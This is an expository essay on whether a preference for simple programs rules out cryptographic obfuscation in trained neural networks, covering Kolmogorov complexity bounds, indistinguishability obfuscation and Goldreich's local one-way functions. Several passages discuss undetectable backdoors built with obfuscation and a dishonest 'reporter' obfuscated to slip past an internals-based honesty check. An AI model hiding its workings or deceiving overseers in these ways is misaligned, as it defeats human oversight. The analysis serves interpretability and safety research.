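# Short programs that are hard to understand: whether simplicity rules out obfuscation in trained neural networks

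## The argument that simple networks are not obfuscated

A neural network is a program that is trained rather than written line by line. Engineers choose its general layout, which consists of a large table of adjustable numbers (the weights) and rules for combining them with an input. A training procedure, usually gradient descent, then adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a set of examples. Each step of gradient descent moves the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error fastest. The resulting program works, but its makers do not know how, and interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to find out.

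How far interpretability can succeed depends partly on a question from cryptography. Cryptographers study ways of rewriting a program so that it does exactly what it did before while its code hides how it does it. They call this obfuscation. If trained networks resembled obfuscated programs, patient reading of the weights would not get anyone very far. One reason for thinking that they do not resemble them appeals to simplicity:

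1. **Training premise.** Training yields networks that are simple by some measure M.
2. **Obfuscation premise.** Obfuscated programs are complex by M.
3. **Conclusion.** Training does not yield obfuscated networks.

The argument is valid as long as M is the same measure in both premises. But "simple" has many meanings. A program can have a short description, few parts, or a short explanation, or it can be easy to find, and it can have one of these properties without the others. It is easy to support the training premise with one meaning and the obfuscation premise with another, but then the conclusion does not follow. The question is therefore whether a single M makes both premises true.

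Both premises have support in the literature. On the training side, *Why AI works* treats learning as a kind of reverse engineering. A vast number of programs would produce the desired output, but the one a deep network finds "tends to be simple", which the paper describes as striking. Mingard, Rees and colleagues, in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, argue from experiments with Boolean functions (functions from bits to bits) that networks owe much of their success to a similar bias toward simplicity, combined with structure in the data. A stronger version of the premise is that training imposes a Solomonoff prior, in which each extra bit of length halves a program's probability. *The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior and sloped valleys in the loss landscape* gives the usual reasoning for this version, which is that simple solutions leave many weights free to vary without harm,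 so they fill large regions of weight space, where training is more likely to end up. The same essay then questions this reasoning, because gradient descent follows the local slope and does not select regions by size.

The obfuscation premise draws support from the software industry's conventional wisdom, described by Asghar, Galbraith and Russello (2016) in *Obfuscation through simplicity*, that obfuscating a program means adding complexity to it. For instance, a programmer might insert an opaque predicate, a test that looks complicated but always has the same result, so that a reader wastes time on code that never runs. Interpretability researchers rely on the converse link, from brevity to understanding. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) defends compressing a model's description as a way to make the model more interpretable. The defence rests partly on an assumption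 that the paper calls explanatory optimism, roughly that the regularities a model exploits often correspond to concepts humans already use. That assumption may be reasonable for typical models, but it gives no assurance about a program designed to be hard to understand.

Asghar and colleagues also show how badly the everyday picture can mislead. Their example is a tax calculator with three branches: no tax up to an income of 35,000, a quarter of the excess up to 80,000, and above that 11,250 plus two fifths of the rest. They replace the branches with one formula. Let s be 1 when income is above 35,000 and t be 1 when it is above 80,000, and otherwise let them be 0. Then

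tax = s(1 − t) × 0.25 × (income − 35,000) + s·t × (11,250 + 0.4 × (income − 80,000)).

The new program has no branches, so it hides the branching structure of the old one. It hides little else. Asghar and colleagues point out that anyone could recover the tax rules by trying a few incomes. If M were the number of branches, the obfuscated program would be simpler than the original, and the obfuscation premise would be false. Theoretical obfuscators work similarly on a larger scale. They force every program into one uniform format, and much of the hiding comes from that uniformity.

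### Programs, circuits and shortest descriptions

Most of the cryptographic results concern circuits. A circuit is a fixed arrangement of AND, OR and NOT gates that turns a fixed number of input bits into a fixed number of output bits. An ordinary program accepts inputs of any length, but once we fix the input length and the running time, a circuit can compute the same function with a moderate increase in size.

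A trained network is effectively a circuit, since a computer stores each weight with finitely many bits and uses gates to multiply and add. Conversely, an artificial neuron that outputs 1 when the weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold, and 0 otherwise, can act as a logic gate. With two inputs of weight 1, a threshold of 1.5 gives AND and a threshold of 0.5 gives OR. One input of weight −1 with a threshold of −0.5 gives NOT. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, a post from the Alignment Research Center, which works on the theory of AI alignment, accordingly treats circuits as about as expressive as neural networks. So if something can be hidden in a circuit, it can also be hidden in some network, though training might never find that network.

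The best-known candidate for M is Kolmogorov complexity. K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x, with no limit on running time. A string of a million zeros has a tiny K, because a short loop prints it. A string of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a K of about a million, because no program much shorter than the string outputs it. The object x can be anything written in bits, including the code of another program or all of a network's weights.

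K depends on the programming language, though only up to a constant. For two languages U and V there is a number c such that

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c for every x,

because a programmer can always put an interpreter for one language in front of a program in the other, and the interpreter has a fixed length. For a network with billions of weights the constant hardly matters. For a rule that fits on one line it can be larger than the quantity we wanted to measure, which is a reason for caution about calling any single tiny program simple in an absolute sense. No algorithm computes K for every x, either. We can show that K(x) is small by exhibiting a short program, but proofs that it is large are rarely available for particular strings.

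### A password check written in two ways

A one-way function is easy to compute but, for typical outputs, infeasible to invert. Nobody has proved that one exists, but cryptographers have good candidates, and most of modern cryptography depends on at least one existing. Let H be a one-way function, and suppose for convenience that it never maps two different inputs to the same output.

A program that opens a door when someone types the right password could store the password in its code and check whether the input x equals it. Anyone who reads the code then learns the password. Alternatively, the programmer could compute h = H(password) in advance, discard the password, and have the program check whether H(x) equals h. Both programs accept the same single input and reject every other, so they compute the same function. But someone who reads the second program learns only h, and would have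 to invert H to get the password.

An obfuscated program's plain version is the readable program it was made from. The plain version of the hash check shows that its function is easy, since it answers yes at one point and no everywhere else. The difficulty is in the code, so the hash check is a *hard implementation* of an easy function. H, by contrast, is a *hard function*. No rewriting of H would make it easy to invert. If one did, an attacker could use it to invert H efficiently, which the definition of a one-way function rules out.

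This difference limits what the argument from simplicity can establish. If a network's task is to compute H, every network that succeeds will be hard to invert, so preferring simple networks cannot lead to one that is easy to invert. The obfuscation premise concerns hard implementations, where a plain version exists and training might have produced it instead.

The hash check also differs from what people usually mean when they call a network incomprehensible. Its code is readable. A competent programmer can say what each line is for and can find the answer for any given x by running it, but cannot work out which x gets a yes. When code is unreadable, the reader cannot say what the parts are for, but may still be able to answer a particular question about what the code does.

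Even a single question that a reader can't answer about a program can be important. A pseudorandom generator is an efficient rule that stretches a short random seed into a long string that no efficient test can tell from random. Let G be a generator that turns n bits into 2n bits, and consider a program that accepts an input x if G(x) equals y. Suppose the program's author chose y either by running G on a secret seed or by tossing 2n coins. If y came from a seed, the program accepts that seed. If y came from coin tosses, the program almost certainly rejects every input, because the 2ⁿ seeds produce at most one in 2ⁿ of the possible strings. A reader who could efficiently tell these two programs apart could also tell G's outputs from random strings, which by definition no efficient test can do. So a program can be short and clear even though no efficient method can reliably determine whether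 it accepts any input.

### What an obfuscator has to hide

An obfuscator is an efficient procedure that turns a program P into another program O(P) with the same function but with code that hides how it works. In *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010) defined this hiding as the virtual black box property. It requires that anything someone can efficiently compute from the code of O(P), they could also efficiently compute just by running P on inputs of their choice.

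For some programs this is within reach. Asghar and colleagues give the password check as their example: the hash version meets the standard in the random oracle model, an idealisation in which H is a truly random function that everyone can query. (If H is merely one-way the guarantee is weaker. Such an H might give away half the bits of the password while keeping the rest safe.)

Barak and colleagues showed in 2001 that the standard cannot be met for programs in general. Their proof centers on two programs, C and D, that both contain the same two long random strings, a and b. Program C returns b on input a, and 0 on anything else. Program D takes another program as input, runs it on a, and outputs 1 if the result is b. Someone who has any code for C, however scrambled, can give that code to D and get 1. Someone who can only query the two programs will in practice never guess a, so they get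 only zeros from C and cannot write a program that makes D output 1. If we replace C with a program that always returns 0, the person with only queries notices no change, but the person with the code sees D's output change, so the code reveals a bit of information that queries do not.

The full proof combines the two programs into one. It also covers circuits, which requires a one-way function because D cannot simply take a circuit larger than itself as input. The result is a family of circuits that no obfuscator, even one with unlimited computing time, can obfuscate in the virtual black-box sense. Any program that computes the same function is enough to reconstruct the original source code in time roughly quadratic in that program's running time, but queries alone do not reveal even one designated bit of it.

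Considering only shallow circuits does little to avoid the result. If factoring is hard, for example, the result extends to threshold circuits of constant depth, whose gates closely resemble the neurons in a network with a fixed number of layers. Barak and colleagues concede that their counterexample is somewhat contrived and stress that they have not ruled out every precise sense of "unintelligible". The obfuscation premise therefore needs a weaker standard to cover programs in general.

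The standard that cryptographers now use most is indistinguishability obfuscation, or iO. *Registered Attribute-Based Encryption with Publicly Verifiable Certified Deletion, Everlasting Security, and More* (2026) states it in the usual form. The obfuscated circuit must agree with the original on every input. And for any two circuits C₀ and C₁ that have the same size and compute the same function, and any efficient test D,

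|Pr[D(iO(C₀)) = 1] − Pr[D(iO(C₁)) = 1]| ≤ negl(λ),

where λ is a security setting and negl(λ) shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in λ. In words, no efficient test can tell from the result which of the two circuits went in. Since 2020 cryptographers have had constructions of iO whose security follows from well-studied assumptions.

iO can hide secrets even though its definition doesn't refer to them, as the password check shows. Suppose we pad the plain version with idle gates until it is as large as the hash version, then obfuscate it. If someone had an efficient method for extracting the secret from the result, they could also take h alone, write the hash check for it, obfuscate that, and apply the same method. The two obfuscated circuits are indistinguishable, so the method would work on the second about as often as on the first. It would then recover the secret from h alone, which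 means inverting H. So if H is hard to invert, iO protects the password even though the original code contained it in readable form. More generally, an iO-obfuscated program hides at least as much as any program of the same size that computes the same function.

### Why ordinary training is the open question

Researchers have shown that someone can deliberately build an obfuscated neural network, but it is still unknown whether ordinary training would produce one. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues used indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) to prove a worst-case result about backdoors, which are hidden changes that make a model misbehave on a secret trigger. For circuits of polynomial size, no efficient defender can reliably recognise the trigger, even when it arrives as an input. In its post on that work, the Alignment Research Center calls it "rather unlikely" that ordinary training would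 produce anything as precise as this construction, but adds that most trained networks are still "largely obfuscated to humans" who try to understand them.

Those two remarks are compatible, because they use the word in different senses. Barak and colleagues joke that "total unintelligibility is the natural state of computer programs", but they are describing code that people find hard to read. An obfuscated program in the cryptographic sense can't be understood by any efficient procedure, including those not yet invented. Networks are illegible at present, which shows that training doesn't guarantee readable code. The argument from simplicity is supposed to settle whether better tools could read them.

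The argument has some merit here. An obfuscated program and its plain version compute the same function, so they make the same errors on the training examples, and a training objective that scores only outputs gives them the same score. Which one training produces must therefore depend on a preference for one kind of code over another, or on which one gradient descent happens to reach. If training does favour low M, and the plain version has lower M, then training should produce the plain version.

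This reasoning fails when the objective also scores what happens inside the network. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes such a case, from a contest for methods of getting an AI system to report what it knows. The contestants wanted to train a "reporter" that answers questions about a scene honestly. A dishonest reporter would instead work out what a human observer would believe and say that, even when someone has tampered with the camera. Some proposals tried to catch the dishonest reporter by checking whether its internals were useful for predicting human behaviour. The counterexample is a dishonest reporter obfuscated so that its internals don't help with that prediction. If the dishonest reporter is much simpler than the honest one to begin with, it may still be simpler after obfuscation. In that case, once the check rules out the unobfuscated version, a preference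 for simplicity favours the obfuscated reporter over the honest one.

The counterexample is a worst case and doesn't predict what training would do, but it clarifies the obfuscation premise. The premise must be that an obfuscated program is more complex than the alternatives that would score equally well, and the objective determines which programs those are. When only outputs count, the alternative is the plain version, so the argument depends on how much the obfuscation increases M. For the password check, with Kolmogorov complexity as M, the increase is small, which weakens the argument. Describing the hash check takes at most the description of the plain check, the code for H and a line saying how to combine them. The code for H is short, and its length doesn't depend on the size of the surrounding network.

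## How short the description of an obfuscated program is

The point about the hash check applies to obfuscated programs in general. Anyone who has the plain version, the obfuscator and a record of the obfuscator's random choices can reproduce the obfuscated program bit for bit. Its Kolmogorov complexity therefore can't be much more than the combined length of those three, however long and tangled the code is.

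Following the notation of Barak and colleagues, let O(P; r) be the program that obfuscator O produces from the plain version P when its coin tosses come out as the string r. With r written as an input, O is a deterministic, computable function of P and r. The bound then follows from three standard inequalities for K, which appear in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*. In each inequality, the constant c is the length of some fixed piece of code that doesn't depend on P, O or r.

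1. Applying a computable function adds at most the description of that function, so K(O(P; r)) ≤ K(P, r) + K(O) + c.
2. Describing two things together costs no more than describing them separately, so K(P, r) ≤ K(P) + K(r) + c.
3. A program can always contain a string written out in full, so K(r) ≤ |r| + 2 log |r| + c. Here |r| is the length of r in bits, and the logarithm (to base 2) pays for marking where r ends.

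Chaining the three gives

K(O(P; r)) ≤ K(P) + K(O) + |r| + 2 log |r| + c.

For a trillion coin tosses, the logarithmic term is only about 80 bits. Strictly, these inequalities hold for the "prefix" variant of K, in which every program marks its own end so that programs can be joined without separators. According to *Conditional Kolmogorov Complexity and Universal Probability* (2012), this variant exceeds the plain one by at most a logarithmic term, so the choice makes no difference here.

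The term |r| can be very large, though. If different coin tosses lead to different outputs, there are 2^|r| possible outputs. There are far fewer short descriptions than that, so most of the outputs have a complexity of about |r| or more. An obfuscator that tosses a trillion coins would typically produce programs with a complexity of about a trillion bits. The obfuscation premise would then seem to hold with K as the measure, but the obfuscator doesn't need that much randomness.

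### Replacing the coin tosses with a seed

Let G be a pseudorandom generator that stretches a 128-bit seed s to the length of r. The modified obfuscator picks s at random and outputs O(P; G(s)). Its output has a much shorter description:

K(O(P; G(s))) ≤ K(P) + K(O) + K(G) + 128 + c.

The code for G is short and the same for every P, so from here on K(O) includes it. The modified obfuscator still preserves the function, because O preserves it for every choice of coins. The remaining step is to check that the modified obfuscator hides as much as before.

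As in the definition of iO, let C₀ and C₁ be equivalent circuits of equal size, and let D be an efficient test. Let a₀ and a₁ be the probabilities that D outputs 1 on C₀ and C₁, respectively, when they are obfuscated with a seed. Let b₀ and b₁ be the same probabilities when the obfuscator uses truly random bits.

If a₀ and b₀ differed noticeably, someone could test whether a string z is random by running O on C₀ with z as the coins and passing the result to D. That procedure is efficient, because O and D are, and it would tell G's outputs from random strings. So a₀ and b₀ are nearly equal, and so are a₁ and b₁, by the same reasoning with C₁. The remaining pair, b₀ and b₁, are nearly equal because O is an indistinguishability obfuscator. Since

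|a₀ − a₁| ≤ |a₀ − b₀| + |b₀ − b₁| + |b₁ − a₁|,

and every term on the right is negligible, D can't tell the two seeded obfuscations apart either. Cryptographers call this a hybrid argument, and Barak and colleagues use one of the same kind for programs that generate random samples.

The test for randomness has C₀ or C₁ built into it, so G must withstand tests that have such extra information, which is a common requirement. In the asymptotic theory, the seed must also grow with the security parameter, but 128 bits is a practical choice because nobody can try 2¹²⁸ seeds.

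The seed is part of the description but need not appear in the obfuscated code, and an attacker who has only the code may have no feasible way to find it. This does not affect K, which depends only on whether a short description exists.

### An example with assumed sizes

The sizes below are invented for illustration and do not describe any particular obfuscator.

| Item | Assumed size in bits |
|---|---|
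| Plain version P, taken to have no shorter description | 8,000,000 (1 megabyte) |
| Obfuscator, including the generator | 800,000 |
| Seed | 128 |
| Instructions for combining them, including the security setting | 1,000 |
| Coin tosses the obfuscator uses | 1,000,000,000,000 |
| Obfuscated program as written | 8,000,000,000,000 (1 terabyte) |

With real coin tosses, the bound on the complexity of the obfuscated program is slightly over a trillion bits. With the seed, it is 8,801,128 bits, or about 1.1 megabytes, so the code as written is roughly 900,000 times longer than its description. Obfuscation adds at most 801,128 bits to the complexity of P, an increase of about a tenth. If P were a thousand times larger, the same obfuscator would still add at most about 801,128 bits, an increase of about 0.01%.

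Obfuscation does have to lengthen a program's text. Lu, Mazor and colleagues show in *Lower Bounds on the Overhead of Indistinguishability Obfuscation* that an efficient iO scheme must add on the order of s/log s gates to a circuit of s gates. Their result rests on the weak assumption that some problems whose solutions are easy to check have no efficient randomised algorithm. The extra gates lengthen the code but add little to its shortest description, because a short recipe generates them.

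### The claim that obfuscation raises Kolmogorov complexity

Mohsen and Pinto (2015) argue the opposite in *Algorithmic Information Theory for Obfuscation Security*. They propose using Kolmogorov complexity to measure how well a program is obfuscated, reasoning that irregular code confuses readers and needs a longer description.

Mohsen and Pinto illustrate this with a loop that adds up the first n whole numbers. One obfuscated version inserts the same opaque predicate three times, and another inserts three different ones. Cyclomatic complexity, a traditional measure that counts independent paths through the code, is 7 for both versions. But the second version gives an attacker three predicates to work out instead of one, and it also compresses less well. They draw on earlier work by Jbara and Feitelson, who used compression to show that long, regular functions are less complex than a line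 count suggests. *Gaming security by obscurity* (2011) had made a related distinction between the "logical complexity" of finding a flaw in code in full view and the computational complexity on which ordinary cryptography rests.

For obfuscation of this everyday kind the measure is reasonable. A programmer who inserts varied junk by hand makes the reader's job harder and the description longer at the same time. The difficulty comes when Mohsen and Pinto turn the idea into a definition. They call an obfuscated program P′ unintelligible relative to P, to a degree u greater than zero, if

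K(P′) ≥ (1 + u) · K(P).

They then prove that the obfuscator's random key must contain at least about u · K(P) bits. Their proof uses the same bound as above, since only the obfuscator and its key can supply the extra complexity. In the example, doubling the complexity of P would take 8,000,000 additional bits, but the obfuscator, the seed and the combining instructions provide about a tenth of that. So u is at most about 0.1, and it shrinks towards zero as P grows. By the hybrid argument, the seeded obfuscator is still as secure, in the iO sense, as the one that uses a trillion random coin tosses. High complexity is therefore not necessary for hiding a program. Mohsen and Pinto themselves point out that it is not sufficient either, because appending a long random string to P can raise the complexity by any amount while leaving P readable.

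They therefore move to a second definition, based on how much P′ reveals about P. The mutual information

I(P; P′) = K(P) − K(P|P′)

is the number of bits that someone saves in describing P by having P′ at hand. (It is symmetric in P and P′, up to a logarithmic term.) P′ is a secure obfuscation if this saving is at most a small fraction of K(P). One of their examples is a password check from which an obfuscator has removed the comments and the meaningful names. No amount of work will recover a deleted comment, so if the comments and names made up most of P's information, the obfuscation is secure in this sense. It also *lowers* the program's complexity. On Mohsen and Pinto's own account, then, obfuscation doesn't have to raise K at all.

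The second definition can't capture information that is present in P′ but infeasible to extract. Suppose P and P′ are circuits. Given unlimited time, someone could run P′ on every possible input, then search through all circuits in order of size for the first one with the same behaviour. If P is that circuit, K(P|P′) is only a constant, and P′ counts as revealing everything about P, however good the obfuscator. Only what P contains beyond its function, such as comments, names and arbitrary choices of layout, can stay hidden in this sense. The definition therefore suits Mohsen and Pinto's purpose of protecting a vendor's implementation of a publicly known function, but it doesn't cover iO, whose security depends on the attacker's limited computing time.

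Mohsen and Pinto's positive results show the same gap. They prove that secure obfuscation is possible when the key is random, independent of the program and about as long as the code. They compare the extreme case to a one-time pad, a cipher that combines a message with an equally long random key and that no amount of computing can break. A 128-bit seed is far too short for that kind of security. They also sketch a variant that limits the running time by replacing K(P|P′) with K^t(P|P′). This is closer to what real attackers can do, but it still counts the length of a missing hint and ignores the work of finding it. If the seed would let its holder undo the obfuscation quickly, P counts as hidden by only about 128 bits, even though nobody could guess them.

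Anyone who applies such definitions must replace K with something computable, normally the length of a compressed file. *Quantitative measures for code obfuscation security*, a later work in the same line, accordingly presents Kolmogorov complexity as a practical measure as well as a theoretical one. But K is only the limit on how far a general-purpose compressor can shrink a file, as *Algorithmic Information Theory* explains, and a real compressor can fall far short of it. An efficient compressor must fall far short on seeded obfuscation, because it has to shrink O(P; G(s)) and O(P; r) by about the same amount. Otherwise the compressed length would reveal whether the coins were real. In the example, the complexity of the seeded program is below nine million bits and that of the other may be a trillion, yet the compressor shrinks both to nearly the same length. Compression scores measure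 the irregularity that an efficient procedure can't remove, which can be very different from K.

### The penalty that remains

The bound shows that obfuscation adds little to K, but a defender of the argument from simplicity can reply that even a small increase may matter. Suppose a learner follows the Solomonoff prior, choosing among programs that fit the data equally well with probabilities proportional to 2^(−K). *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* describes this weighting, known as the universal distribution, as "a rigorous form of Occam's razor". Under it, even a small percentage increase in K can make the learner much less likely to choose a program.

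Compare the plain version P with one particular obfuscated version, made with one particular seed. If nothing describes the obfuscated version more briefly than the recipe does, it has about K(O) + 128 more bits of complexity than P, and its probability is lower by a factor of 2^(K(O) + 128). But there are 2¹²⁸ seeds, and any of them would give an obfuscated program. If they all give different ones, the total weight is about

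2¹²⁸ × 2^(−(K(P) + K(O) + 128)) = 2^(−(K(P) + K(O))).

The seed has cancelled, and obfuscated versions as a group are less likely than P by a factor of about 2^K(O).

A theorem in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* gives the same result without assuming that the seeds lead to different programs. For any computable probability distribution f, the universal distribution gives each string x at least 2^(−(K(f) + c)) times the probability f(x). Let f be the distribution of O's outputs on P. Describing f takes about K(P) + K(O) bits, so the outputs have a total weight of at least about 2^(−(K(P) + K(O))). This bound also holds if O tosses a trillion real coins, because each output is then much less probable but there are correspondingly more outputs. The pseudorandom generator therefore greatly affects the complexity of any single obfuscated program but barely affects the probability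 of getting some obfuscated program.

The penalty of K(O) bits is the same whether P is a megabyte or a terabyte. It can be a tiny share of the whole description and still make the odds against obfuscation enormous. With the assumed 800,000 bits, the odds are 2^800,000 to one, a number with about 240,000 digits. Even if an obfuscator could be written in 1,000 bits, the odds would still be about 10³⁰¹ to one. A learner that followed the prior exactly would practically never produce an obfuscated program when the plain version was available.

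The calculation gives a lower bound on the weight of obfuscated programs, while the argument from simplicity needs an upper bound. Some other route to hard-to-read code might have a shorter description than any known obfuscator, especially because K ignores running time. Barak and colleagues describe an obfuscator that needs only a few lines of code. Given a circuit C, it goes through all circuits of the same size in alphabetical order and outputs the first one that computes the same function. Two equivalent circuits of equal size produce exactly the same output, so no test can tell which one went in, and the indistinguishability condition is met perfectly. The search takes exponential time, but that doesn't affect the obfuscator's description length. The output may not hide anything, however. The proof that iO protects a password relied on an attacker being able to run the obfuscator, which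 is impossible here, and the first circuit in alphabetical order might be quite readable.

The penalty of K(O) bits also depends on what else is in the description. If P already contains the code for an obfuscator, pointing to that code takes far fewer bits than repeating it. The choice of programming language matters too, since the penalty would fall to a few bits in a language with a built-in obfuscation command. Such a language would be unnatural, but it shows that the definition of K does not determine the size of a fixed penalty like this one. To rely on the penalty, one would have to specify which language matches a neural network's inductive bias.

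### What the comparison needs

The odds of 2^K(O) to one compare the obfuscated program with a plain version, so they apply only when a plain version scores as well. Hard functions have no such version, and an objective that also scores a program's internals can rule out the plain version, as with the dishonest reporter.

The learner must also follow the prior very closely. If the plain version is eight billion bits long, a learner that judged complexity to within one percent could be wrong by 80 million bits. That is a hundred times what the obfuscator is assumed to add, so the learner's preference for simplicity could easily fail to distinguish the plain version from the obfuscated one. No training procedure can follow the prior exactly, since no algorithm computes K. *How complex are myopic imitators*, a post on what a learner with a strong preference for short programs would produce,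 treats such a learner as a limiting case. Its author is "quite confident" that the assumptions don't apply to current deep learning, which seems to involve circuits and interpolation more than the kind of programs the post considers.

Finally, people or their tools have to be able to understand the simplest program that fits, and nothing in the prior ensures that they can. Readable source code contains comments and descriptive names, which add bits without affecting the output, so a learner that minimises K would drop them. Some very short programs are hard to predict or invert even though no obfuscator produced them. The regularities in a large network may also be beyond human understanding, even when written down. In *Competing with sampling*, the Alignment Research Center allows that a formal explanation of a network's structure could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible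 to a human, so it looks for algorithms that could use such an explanation in place of a human reader. If trained networks are like that, a penalty of K(O) bits might well keep obfuscated versions out, but no person could read the network that training produced instead.

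## Functions whose output bits each depend on a few input bits

A simple program can be hard to invert even if nobody has deliberately obfuscated it. *Candidate One-Way Functions Based on Expander Graphs* (Goldreich, 2000) proposes a function that computes each output bit by applying the same small rule to a few input bits. Anyone can read the rule and run the function. But if the designer chooses the rule well, along with which input bits each output bit depends on, nobody knows an efficient way to find an input that produces a typical output.

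The function has two public parts. The *predicate* P is a rule that turns d bits into one bit, where d is a small number. The *wiring* is a list of m entries, S₁ to S_m, each of which names d of the n input bits. To compute output bit i, the function looks up the inputs named in S_i and applies P to them:

y_i = P(x restricted to S_i).

Much of the later research uses a five-input predicate that Mossel, Shpilka and Trevisan introduced:

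P(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄, x₅) = x₁ ⊕ x₂ ⊕ x₃ ⊕ (x₄ AND x₅).

The symbol ⊕ stands for XOR, which gives 1 when an odd number of the bits are 1 and 0 otherwise. Suppose there are eight input bits, x = 10110101, and we pick some wiring arbitrarily. The first four output bits are then:

| Output | Inputs to the XOR | Inputs to the AND | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 5, 7 | 1, 4 | 0 ⊕ 0 ⊕ 0 ⊕ (1 AND 1) | 1 |
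| 2 | 1, 3, 8 | 2, 6 | 1 ⊕ 1 ⊕ 1 ⊕ (0 AND 1) | 1 |
| 3 | 4, 6, 7 | 3, 5 | 1 ⊕ 1 ⊕ 0 ⊕ (1 AND 0) | 0 |
| 4 | 3, 5, 8 | 4, 6 | 1 ⊕ 0 ⊕ 1 ⊕ (1 AND 1) | 1 |

An attacker who sees the wiring and the output string 1101 wants to find an input that produces that string. Each output bit is easy to satisfy on its own, since 16 of the 32 settings of its five inputs give the right value. But the outputs share inputs. For example, input 4 feeds outputs 1, 3 and 4, and must have the same value in all three. The attacker can try all 256 settings of eight inputs, but 1,000 inputs have far too many settings to try, so the attacker has to find some structure to exploit.

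### Choosing the predicate

If the predicate were XOR alone, every output bit would give a linear equation in the unknown input bits. Gaussian elimination, which adds equations together to eliminate unknowns one by one, solves a thousand such equations in about a billion elementary steps. The AND prevents this because it multiplies two unknowns.

The attacker could try ignoring the AND. It equals 0 for three of the four settings of its inputs, so the equation y = x₁ ⊕ x₂ ⊕ x₃ holds about three quarters of the time. But elimination adds many equations together, and the errors accumulate. If the errors are independent, the sum of k equations is correct with probability 1/2 + 2^(−k−1). For k = 20, that is less than one in a million above 1/2.

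Goldreich also ruled out some other predicates, such as an OR of all the inputs, whose equations are easy to solve for a different reason. He expected most predicates to be good and recommended picking one at random. In later afterthoughts he reported that he had become less confident, in particular because Bogdanov and Qiao had shown that the predicate must give 0 and 1 equally often when the output is somewhat longer than the input.

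Five inputs per output is also the minimum for many purposes. *Revisiting the Concrete Security of Goldreich's Pseudorandom Generator* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2021) recounts earlier results showing that when each output depends on three inputs, an efficient test can tell the outputs from random bits once there are four times as many outputs as inputs. When each output depends on four inputs, an efficient test can do this once there are 24 times as many outputs as inputs.

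### Choosing the wiring

A good predicate doesn't help if the wiring is bad. Suppose the wiring splits the input bits into separate groups of ten, and each output bit depends on a single group. The attacker can then try all 1,024 settings of each group independently and combine the results.

Goldreich analysed a more general attack of this kind. The attacker goes through the output bits one at a time and keeps a list of all the partial inputs that agree with the outputs so far. An output that involves new inputs lengthens the list, since the attacker must consider every setting of them, and each output's value then rules some entries out. If the first i outputs involve u different inputs, the list has on average at least

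2^(u − i)

entries. If output j reads inputs j to j + 4, then i outputs involve i + 4 inputs, and this bound never rises above 16. (One step of a cellular automaton has wiring of this sort, since each cell reads only its neighbours.) For the attack to fail, u − i must become large at some point whatever order the attacker chooses. Goldreich therefore required the wiring to be *expanding*: for some number k, any k outputs together must involve many more than k inputs.

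Random wiring almost always has this property. With 256 inputs, 256 outputs and ten inputs per output, Goldreich calculated that some stage of the attack would need a list of at least 2⁷⁷ entries on average. The chance of randomly choosing a wiring for which this is false is at most 2⁻⁸¹.

Applebaum's *The Cryptographic Hardness of Random Local Functions* surveys proofs that expansion defeats a wider class of attacks. These attacks read a few output bits at a time, set one input bit based on what they have read so far, and backtrack when they reach a contradiction. They take exponential time on average for most predicates with enough inputs, when the output length is proportional to the input length. The proofs don't cover attacks that use all the equations at once, such as Gaussian elimination, and the known limits come from attacks of that kind.

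### How many output bits are safe

More output bits give the attacker more equations, so there must be a limit to how many the function can safely have. The stretch is the ratio of output length to input length. A local function with more outputs than inputs may be a pseudorandom generator, with x as its seed, and its usefulness depends on the stretch. For instance, modern constructions of iO use local generators with n inputs and n^s outputs, for some s above 1.

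One way to attack the five-input predicate is to treat every product of two inputs as a new unknown, which makes the equations linear. With 1,000 inputs there are 499,500 products, so the attacker needs roughly half a million outputs. In general, the attack takes about n² log n outputs for n inputs.

A better attack goes back to the equations that hold three quarters of the time:

1. The attacker looks for pairs of outputs that have two of their three XOR inputs in common. Adding the two equations cancels the shared inputs and leaves an equation in two unknowns, which is correct with probability 5/8.
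2. Once there are enough of these, a standard optimisation method finds an input x′ that satisfies many of them. This x′ agrees with the true input in noticeably more than half its bits.
3. The attacker then corrects x′ bit by bit, letting all the equations that contain a given bit vote on its value.

The first step needs about n^1.5 outputs for n inputs. With 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, there are only about 144 suitable pairs, too few to connect 1,000 unknowns. With 31,600 outputs, which is about 1,000^1.5, there are about 9,000 suitable pairs.

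No other five-input predicate raises this limit. A predicate that resists the first attack must contain products of many inputs, and by a theorem of Siegenthaler, such a predicate agrees too often with the XOR of a few of its inputs, which makes the second attack easier. Applebaum combines the two attacks to show that about n^(⌊2d/3⌋/2) · log n outputs are enough to efficiently invert every predicate with d inputs. For d = 5 the exponent is 1.5. More inputs per output raise the limit, and Applebaum conjectures that for every exponent c above 1, some predicate with a constant number of inputs stays hard to invert with n^c outputs.

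These limits describe what happens as n grows, and they are a poor guide to particular sizes. Yang and colleagues attacked the five-input predicate by guessing input bits. Once the attacker guesses one input of an AND, the equation containing it becomes linear, because the AND is 0 if the guess is 0 and equals the other input if the guess is 1. Their attack chooses each guess based on the earlier ones, so that many other bits follow without guessing. It then uses a method from error correction to spread partial information about the remaining bits through the equations.

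The attack broke every size that Couteau and colleagues had proposed in 2018. One, with 1,024 inputs and about 4,500 outputs, was supposed to require 2⁸⁰ operations to break, but the attack needs only about 2⁵³, which is feasible. In experiments with 1,024 inputs and 16,384 outputs (half of n^1.5), Yang and colleagues recovered the input after solving about 4,400 linear systems on average. They suggested new sizes and recommended richer predicates for anyone who needs both high stretch and high security.

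### The evidence for hardness

Nobody has proved that Goldreich's function is hard to invert, and nobody expects a proof soon, because it would imply that P ≠ NP. The security of most cryptographic functions is at least based on a well-studied problem such as factoring. Goldreich said from the start that this does not seem to be true of his function, and he proposed the question of whether it is hard to invert as a new open problem.

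Some partial results support the conjecture. *Time-Space Tradeoffs for Distinguishing Distributions and Applications to Security of Goldreich's PRG (2020)* proves that, with suitable predicates, an attacker with limited memory can't tell the outputs from random bits when the wiring and outputs arrive as a stream.

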